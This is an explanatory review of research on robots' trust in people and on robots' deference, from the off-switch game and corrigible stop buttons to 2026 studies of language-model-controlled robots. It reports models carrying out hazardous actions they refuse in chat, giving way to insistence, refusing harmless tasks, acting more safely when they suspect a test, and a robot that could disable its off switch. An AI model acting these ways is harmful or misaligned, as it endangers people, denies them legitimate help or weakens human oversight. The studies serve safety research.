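In all seven papers that used a self-driving car, a person trusted the car and never the reverse, which the reviewers call a gap in the research. Driving is an obvious use for artificial trust, since a car may need to estimate whether a pedestrian will wait at the kerb or whether a distracted driver can take over. But the gap may be smaller than it seems, because two other driving studies gave artificial trust to an agent that the reviewers did not classify as a vehicle. The search also covered only papers with the word "trust" in their title,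 abstract or keywords, so it would have missed work like that of Fisac and colleagues, who call a closely related estimate "model confidence" in their abstract.

### Writing people off too soon

Robots often have to judge people on very little evidence, as Pepper did in its six trials. Six honest suggestions in a row are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with someone who misleads the robot up to 39 per cent of the time.

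Early mistakes matter more if the robot stops testing its estimate. Suppose a robot uses Laplace's rule to estimate a porter's success rate, and stops giving her trays once the estimate falls below 50 per cent. This happens as soon as her failures outnumber her successes. If her true success rate is 80 per cent, there is a 20 per cent chance that she drops the first tray and never gets another. Including later failures, the chance that the robot permanently stops giving her trays is 25 per cent.

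A robot that trusts someone too much can discover its mistake, because it will keep giving her trays and see her drop them. If it trusts her too little, it won't give her trays and so won't see that she can carry them. The robot should therefore keep offering tasks to people it doubts, starting with ones where failure does little harm, such as carrying empty cups.

### Slow or disabled people

A robot's model of what a person can do can be unfair even with plenty of evidence, because its designers decide what counts as success. If a robot expects people to lay a table in five minutes, and a man with arthritis does it perfectly in ten, the robot will count it as a failure every time. The designers may also misjudge what a task requires. A wheelchair user may be unable to hold a tray in front of her but can easily carry it on her lap, so a robot that treats standing balance as essential would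 refuse her a task she can do.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' rule for updating after a single task can also lower the robot's estimate of every capability that a failed task demanded, whichever one caused the failure. If a person drops a heavy box because her grip is weak, the robot could trust her eyesight less. Their gentler method could separate the two capabilities if the robot had seen her do enough tasks that demanded good eyesight but little strength.

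Robots could also judge a person's ability by the group they belong to. Suppose half of the people who use walking frames can carry a cup safely 95 per cent of the time and the other half 25 per cent. A robot that gives all of them a 60 per cent chance is calibrated for the group but wrong about every person in it. If it hands over a cup only when the chance is above 70 per cent, it will refuse everyone, including the half who would almost always succeed.

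Some proposed models are less grounded in evidence. According to Vinanzi and colleagues, researchers have tried to judge people's trustworthiness from facial features, and a shop's security robot could use trust estimates to pick out suspicious behaviour. Such a robot could flag someone as a possible thief because a disability makes them move unusually. Vinanzi and colleagues also warn that models of artificial trust have difficulty with diverse groups of users.

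Fisac and colleagues' approach avoids part of this problem. When someone with a walking frame moves in a way the drone's model didn't predict, the drone lowers its confidence in the model and gives the person more room, without rating them as less rational or less able. This seems the right default for physical safety. It would work less well for a robot that has to come close to be useful, since people who move unusually might wait longer for it to bring their medicine. Fisac and colleagues report no separate results for people who walk with difficulty, so it is unclear how much room the drone would give them.

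### Unable or unwilling

A nurse may fail to do what a robot asks because she can't or because she has something more important to do. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023), in *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, recommend that robots and other artificial teammates estimate a person's competence and willingness separately. They take this distinction from work by Falcone and Castelfranchi.

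Suppose a nurse does 6 of the 10 things a robot asks of her. A single trust score of 0.6 would not show whether she tried all 10 and failed at 4, or could have done all 10 but declined 4. If she failed, the robot should ask for easier things or show her how to do them; if she declined, it should find out when she is free.

A robot that mistakes a refusal for an inability can badly misjudge what a person can do. If the porter, whose strength the robot estimates at between 0.4 and 0.8, refuses the tray because a patient has just fallen, and the robot records this as a failure, its trust in her for carrying trays drops from 0.75 to 0. The robot then underestimates her strength because she made a sensible decision.

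The third part of Falcone and Castelfranchi's account is how much the truster depends on the other person for the task. Centeio Jorge and colleagues add that, in a team, the robot should also consider how much the person depends on it. A search-and-rescue robot might stop its own work to help a teammate in danger, even if it has little confidence that she could do the same for it.

A robot can't observe willingness directly, and people's behaviour is an imperfect guide to it. In an online experiment, Centeio Jorge and colleagues had people choose which of two artificial agents to help in a simulated supermarket. Participants could then fetch the product, lie about having fetched it or give up. The researchers also asked participants how trustworthy they considered themselves, but point out that people can be wrong about this. They conclude that there is no true value of a person's trustworthiness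 to check a robot's estimate against. They suggest comparing the results of the robot's decisions with those of a robot that always trusts people, one that never does and one that decides at random.

This is a sensible test of whether the estimates are useful, but the conclusion is too broad for simple tasks. A robot can count how often a porter carries a tray safely, just as a nurse can count how often the robot brings the right drug. It is much harder to know whether someone who gave up on a task was unwilling, confused or tired.

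### How people respond to being distrusted

Five papers in the 2026 review gave artificial trust to a humanoid robot. In four of them, the robot showed people how much it trusted them through signals such as speech or movement. None of the work on the systems described above measured how people felt about the robot's estimate of them, so we have to reason from related evidence.

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan's experiment with the pasteurisation plant suggests that people may react less strongly to distrust from a robot than from another person. Feeling distrusted affected what participants did only when they believed that a person would take over the pump. However, the automatic controller in that experiment did not judge anyone, and a robot that took a tray out of someone's hands might provoke a stronger reaction.

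People don't necessarily resent a robot that assesses them. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which people put more trust in a robot that took account of their intentions and abilities. People may like a robot that notices what they are good at. This is weak evidence about how people react to a robot's distrust, though, because a robot can adapt to people's abilities without telling them it doubts them.

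Even someone who doesn't mind the robot's distrust can be worse off because of it. Suppose an elderly man drops two plates and his robot starts carrying all the dishes. He gets less practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did when automation took over their work, and he may lose abilities he wanted to keep. He might also hide his next mistake, or avoid anything difficult while the robot is watching, which would make the robot's record of him less accurate.

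The robot's wording probably matters. Saying "I'll take the plates because you drop them" judges the man. The robot could divide the work the same way by saying "I can take the heavy plates if you bring the glasses", which leaves him free to refuse. But a robot shouldn't use politeness to hide a judgement that affects him. If it has stopped giving him certain tasks because of his record, he should be able to see the record and correct it, for example by pointing out that the two plates he dropped were wet.

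### Whether calibration means the same in both directions

As with people's trust in robots, a robot's trust in a person is calibrated if it matches how reliably the person does the task, and it has good resolution if it separates the tasks she will manage from those she won't. In one way, calibration is easier to measure for robots than for people. A nurse's questionnaire rating can't be compared with a success rate, but a trust of 0.75 in Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' model is a probability, so the robot's maker can check whether people succeed at about 75 per cent of the tasks with that rating. A weighted sum of success and speed can't be checked this way because it doesn't predict anything in particular.

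The check covers only the tasks that the robot leaves to people. A nurse who has stopped using a delivery robot has the same problem, because she no longer sees how well it works.

A robot's estimate of a person's reliability can change that reliability, because people can lose skills they don't practise. A delivery robot doesn't usually lose skill when people stop using it. Suppose a porter carries trays safely 80 per cent of the time, but the robot puts her chances at 40 per cent and rarely lets her carry one. If lack of practice eventually reduces her success rate to 40 per cent, the robot's estimate will have become accurate because the robot made her worse at her job. Designers should therefore check whether the people who work with the robot are losing skills, as well as whether its estimates match their performance.

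Undertrust can also harm people in ways it can't harm machines. Leaving a delivery robot idle wastes money, but someone who is no longer allowed to carry her own tea loses some of her independence. The robot should consider that independence when it decides what to do, without overestimating her ability. Suppose she carries a cup safely 85 per cent of the time and the robot does so 95 per cent of the time. If a spill takes ten minutes to clean up, letting her carry the cup adds an average of one minute of cleaning. The robot should let her if carrying it herself is worth more than that to her. If the tea is hot enough to scald her, a spill would do much more harm, and a cup with a lid may be the better answer.

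A robot near moving people should likewise separate prediction from caution. A drone does better to predict people's movements as accurately as it can and accept only a very small risk of hitting them. If it deliberately exaggerated how erratically they walk, it would make wide detours around everyone.

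## When a robot should follow, question or refuse an instruction

A person's right to give a robot orders is separate from how good their judgement is. An estimate of someone's competence helps a robot predict whether an order will turn out well, while authority determines whose decision it is. A visiting engineer may know better than any nurse how a delivery robot should get past a broken door, but she has no right to send it to another ward. The robot should take away a patient's lunch tray when he tells it to, even if he may be unwise to refuse the meal.

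*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a paper on robots that deliberately disobey, gives the example of a blind man who tells a robot guide dog to go when it isn't safe. Suppose the robot has detected an oncoming car that the man doesn't know about. He is entitled to decide where they walk, and his judgement may be excellent, but the robot can stay put and tell him about the car without undermining his authority, because he would not have given the order had he known.

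Authority also has limits. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, the roboticist Gordon Briggs accepted a comparison between robots and soldiers, who have to obey many orders they think unwise but are supposed to refuse ones they believe are illegal.

### The off-switch game

The best-known analysis of deference concerns judgement. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot designed to serve a person's interests but uncertain what they are. It has three choices:

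- act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- tell her what it plans to do and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off

Suppose a home robot could throw out a pile of old papers. There is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants them gone, which would make the action worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that she wants to keep them, which would make it worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, it throws the papers out only when she wants them gone, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

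If she judges rightly only with probability *q*, she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10*q* − 0.4 × 10(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4

This is more than 2 only if *q* is above 0.6, which is also the robot's own chance of being right if it acts. When a good result and a bad one matter equally, deferring is better than acting only if the person is more likely to be right than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be fairly sure that it should keep driving, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

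Unequal stakes change how reliable a person must be for the robot to wait for their decision. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, but throwing out the wrong ones would be worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4, and waiting for a person who is right with probability *q* is worth 14*q* − 5. The robot should therefore wait if *q* is above about 64 per cent, even if the person is right less often than the robot.

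People may also judge important matters better than trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming that a person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*)), where a higher *β* means worse judgement. With a *β* of 5, she is right about 88 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake, but only 55 per cent of the time when 1 point is. A robot that estimated *q* from her decisions about trivial matters would therefore underrate her judgement on important ones.

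The robot's confidence in itself has to be accurate too. If it is right 60 per cent of the time but believes it is right 99 per cent of the time, it will act without waiting for a person who is right 90 per cent of the time. It then gets 2 points on average instead of 5. A robot with too little confidence waits too often and is of little use.

The game covers a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *updated deference*, describes a related problem. A robot may defer to people because they know something it doesn't, but it no longer has that reason once it has learned all it can from observing them.

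### Learning what someone wants from imperfect orders

In the off-switch game, the person can only allow or stop an action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a series of orders, some of them mistaken. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from the orders and acts on that.

Suppose a distracted man tells his robot where to put the milk. He wants it in the fridge, but on average he says the cupboard by mistake one time in five. A robot that obeys each order puts the milk in the right place 80 per cent of the time. A robot that follows the majority of his last five orders is right 94 per cent of the time, because he rarely makes three or more mistakes in five orders.

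Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot's model of the person is correct, a robot that infers the person's preferences in the best way never does worse on average than one that obeys every order. The two do equally well only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, the first robot does better by disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to follow only the right orders. When people make more mistakes, the robot has more room to improve on their orders, but it also takes longer to learn what they want.

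The robot can lose this advantage if its model is wrong. Suppose a quarter of the cartons are long-life milk, which the man wants in the cupboard, and the robot can't tell the difference. He mostly orders "fridge", so the robot eventually puts every carton there and is right 75 per cent of the time, whereas obeying him would be right 80 per cent of the time. The robot would also treat his correct orders about long-life milk as slips.

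The same thing happened in Milli and colleagues' simulations. Robots disobeyed too often when their models left out features that mattered to the person, and they could do worse than obedient robots. When the models instead included irrelevant features, the robots disobeyed less than they would have with the correct model but still did better than obedient ones. Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

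The researchers also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten or so orders and checks whether each one could be explained by preferences its model allows. If many can't be, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. The test would not help with the milk, though, because a liking for cupboards would explain an order to put a carton in one. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

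### A stop button that doesn't depend on the robot's estimates

A robot that defers only when *q* is high enough has to estimate *q*, and its estimate may be wrong. Suppose the owner of the papers is right 90 per cent of the time, but the robot estimates 50 per cent. It calculates that waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so it acts, although waiting is really worth 5. She can't correct it by reaching for the switch, because the robot will take that as another of her mistakes. A single fault can also make the robot misjudge both the situation and the person. A robot with a dirty camera might see an empty corridor and conclude that the nurse shouting "stop" is confused.

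*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button should work even if the robot's goals or beliefs are badly wrong. It proposes a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else the robot does. The robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module, and some incentive to keep it.

One way to provide such incentives is to rank the robot's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference and keeping the off switch usable strictly above doing the task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the robot learns these goals. A separate module that intervenes regardless of the robot's goals is a useful second defence.

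An unconditional stop gives a worse result when the robot's doubts about its owner are justified. If she is in fact right only half the time, letting her decide about the papers is worth 1 point less than acting at once. But if she is right 90 per cent of the time, ignoring her loses 3 points. With these numbers, always letting her decide is better if the robot's low estimate of her is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

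The argument supports letting people stop the robot, but not letting them make it do whatever they want. Some deliveries will be late if any visitor can stop a hospital cart, but the drugs may go missing if any visitor can also choose where it goes.

Stopping can be dangerous too, for example when a robotaxi is on a railway crossing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore allows shutdown behaviour to vary with the circumstances. A robot carrying a mug should not just let go or freeze, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, suggests that it could put the mug down if a suitable surface is within reach. Engineers can choose such responses in advance, so that the robot has to work out how to stop safely but not whether the person was right to stop it.

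When the passenger is a toddler, the car needs a rule about who has the authority to stop it. The designers can give the stop button to a parent or a remote operator and keep it out of the child's reach. This protects the child, and the car doesn't have to judge whether a person is thinking clearly each time someone presses the button.

### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

There are many reasons for a robot not to follow an instruction. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts one, such as a request that a home robot carry a pan of hot soup to the table.

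1. **Knowledge.** Does the robot know how to do it? If there are two pans on the hob and it can't tell which holds the soup, it should ask.
2. **Capacity.** Is it physically able to? If the pan is too heavy, it could offer to carry the soup in bowls.
3. **Priority and timing.** Can it do so now? If it is helping a grandmother out of her chair, the soup should wait.
4. **Social role.** Does the speaker's role oblige the robot to do it? If a visiting seven-year-old gave the order, the robot should check with a parent.
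5. **Permissibility.** Would it break a moral or safety rule? If a baby is crawling between the hob and the table, the robot should refuse for the moment and say why.

The fourth condition concerns authority, and the fifth limits it. None of the conditions depends on whether the speaker usually has good judgement. A parent who often forgets where the baby is can still ask the robot for soup, and the robot protects the baby by checking the floor.

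Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their system on a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table. When a man told it to walk forward, it declined because there was nothing ahead to support it. He repeated the order, and it objected that walking on was unsafe. He then promised to catch it, and it walked. Unlike the repeated order, his promise gave the robot a reason to conclude that the danger had gone. However, the robot accepted the promise without any way of checking that he would keep it.

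The researchers' safety rule is also too strict for a kitchen. It counts any action that could possibly harm someone as unsafe, which always includes carrying hot soup. A usable rule has to account for how likely the harm is and the drawbacks of asking or refusing.

### The cost of acting, asking and refusing

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, proposes a rule of this kind for robots that use language models. The system estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and then chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. These are Derner's costs:

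| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that the order to carry the soup is clear, and puts the chance that it is unsafe at 10 per cent because the baby might be on the floor. The expected loss is 2 (0.1 × 20) for carrying the soup, 1.1 for asking and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot should ask. If the order must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should act without asking only when it is more than 18/19, or about 95 per cent, sure that the order is clear. It should refuse when it is less than 40 per cent sure.

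In tests on household instructions, this method had an average penalty of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, including telling the language model the penalties. It accepted none of the 142 unsafe instructions in Derner's tests, though by the rule of three the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. The tests used only written descriptions, so they did not measure whether a robot could notice for itself that a baby was present.

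The penalties reflect the operator's priorities. A penalty of 20 makes one unsafe action as bad as 20 needless questions, which is far too low if the action could kill someone. Derner also counts any order from an unauthorised person as unsafe. This is convenient, but it penalises obeying a visiting child's request for a biscuit as heavily as obeying an order to pour boiling water near a baby.

### Harmful orders that language-model robots accept

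Many language models refuse dangerous requests in conversation, but several studies from 2026 show that they often accept similar requests when they control a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that the most cautious of eight earlier systems tested on a benchmark called SafeAgentBench rejected only 10 per cent of explicitly hazardous tasks.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a screwdriver in a toaster. The models refused 73 per cent of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18 to 25 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models also controlled a real two-armed robot, and refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials when they directed the positions of its grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which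 had refused every request in text, refused none on the real robot.

The models' trouble identifying objects was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave them a list of the objects, the models refused 82 per cent of the text requests involving the burner, the toaster and a battery pack to be put in water. With the same list, they refused none of these tasks while controlling the simulated robot's grippers.

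Sun and colleagues used the real robot's records to identify four reasons why models failed to refuse or refused on doubtful grounds. Some models were unsure what an object was, and some misidentified it. Others identified it correctly but didn't work out what would happen. In the runs where models went ahead with the can, none mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. Still others understood what they were doing and did it anyway. The refusals weren't always reassuring either. When the task was to stab a doll, about half of the refusals made before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real baby.

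Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tested whether it would help to ask a model if it would carry out an instruction before letting it act. GPT-6 Astra controlled a cheap robot arm in three harmful household tasks, including putting a knife in a toy basket. It never refused in 15 trials. It completed the harmful action in four and failed in the rest because it handled the objects badly. Grover then showed the same model the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry out each instruction. It answered no for all 15 trials, but agreed to all 15 harmless instructions used for comparison.

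This safeguard is promising and easy to add, but the sample is small. Grover tried the question on recorded images, so nobody knows whether it would catch dangers that arise once the robot is moving. He also didn't test whether simply telling the model to act safely would work as well.

### Mistaken orders, and harmless ones left undone

The people in these two studies asked for something plainly harmful. In ordinary life, someone is more likely to give a reasonable order without noticing a danger. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks of this kind, such as lighting a candle under a curtain or putting away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. In each task, the right response was to decline and tell a person.

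Across all six models, the rate of unsafe actions was 14 per cent when Alt asked in chat what a robot should do, and 47 per cent when the models controlled a simulated arm. The last two columns of the table cover all tests in which a model controlled a robot step by step.

| | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe with simulated arm | Took a safe alternative when there was one | Left harmless tasks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
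| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 31% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 34% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 23% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% | 11–31% | 53% | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less | 16% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 10% or less | 16% | 28% |

The whole increase came from the first three models, which their makers publish for anyone to run. In 73 per cent of unsafe episodes, models flagged the danger before acting. DeepSeek's model, for example, noted that pouring bleach into acid would produce chlorine gas, but poured it anyway and planned to mention the danger in its report afterwards.

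The two GPT models had the opposite fault. They left a fifth or more of the harmless tasks undone, mostly in the laboratory, where they often stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid. They also usually declined dangerous tasks even when there was a safe way to do them. But 37 per cent of the unfinished tasks followed a failed movement or other command, so some were not refusals. Asking where to pour a liquid is also a much smaller fault than making chlorine gas, though needless questions, like false alarms, can lead to disuse.

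GPT-6 Astra was very cautious in Alt's tests but refused nothing in Grover's, even though Alt adapted the knife task from Grover. Alt's robots could speak to the person and stop at any time, while Grover's could only move, report that they had finished or give up on a goal they couldn't achieve. A model may be less likely to object when it has no obvious way to do so, but neither study tested this, and the tasks and controls differed in other ways.

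Alt's results come from a simulated arm and only eleven tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough. Models that appeared to suspect they were being tested acted unsafely less often, so they might act unsafely more often in a real kitchen.

### What it should take to override a refusal

When a model declined one of Alt's dangerous tasks, a scripted operator insisted, without giving any new information about the danger. Models then complied in 10 per cent of these cases in chat and 22 per cent when controlling a robot, usually the first time the operator insisted. The GPT models never did. When controlling a robot, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original order in only 2 of 220 dangerous tasks, but complied in another 54 after the operator insisted.

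Never giving way was right in these tasks because the danger was real and nothing had changed. It would have been wrong if the person had moved the baby out of the kitchen. Alt suggests that robots need rules about who may override a refusal and what that person must say, such as acknowledging the specific danger. A parent who says "I'm holding the baby, bring the soup" has given the robot a fact it can check, while one who says only "it'll be fine" may not know that the baby is on the floor.

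Alt's tasks did not include people entitled to accept a risk to themselves. A man who knows his tea is scalding can reasonably tell the robot to bring it, even if the robot estimates that he will probably burn his tongue. But he has no right to accept the risk for a child sitting under the tray.
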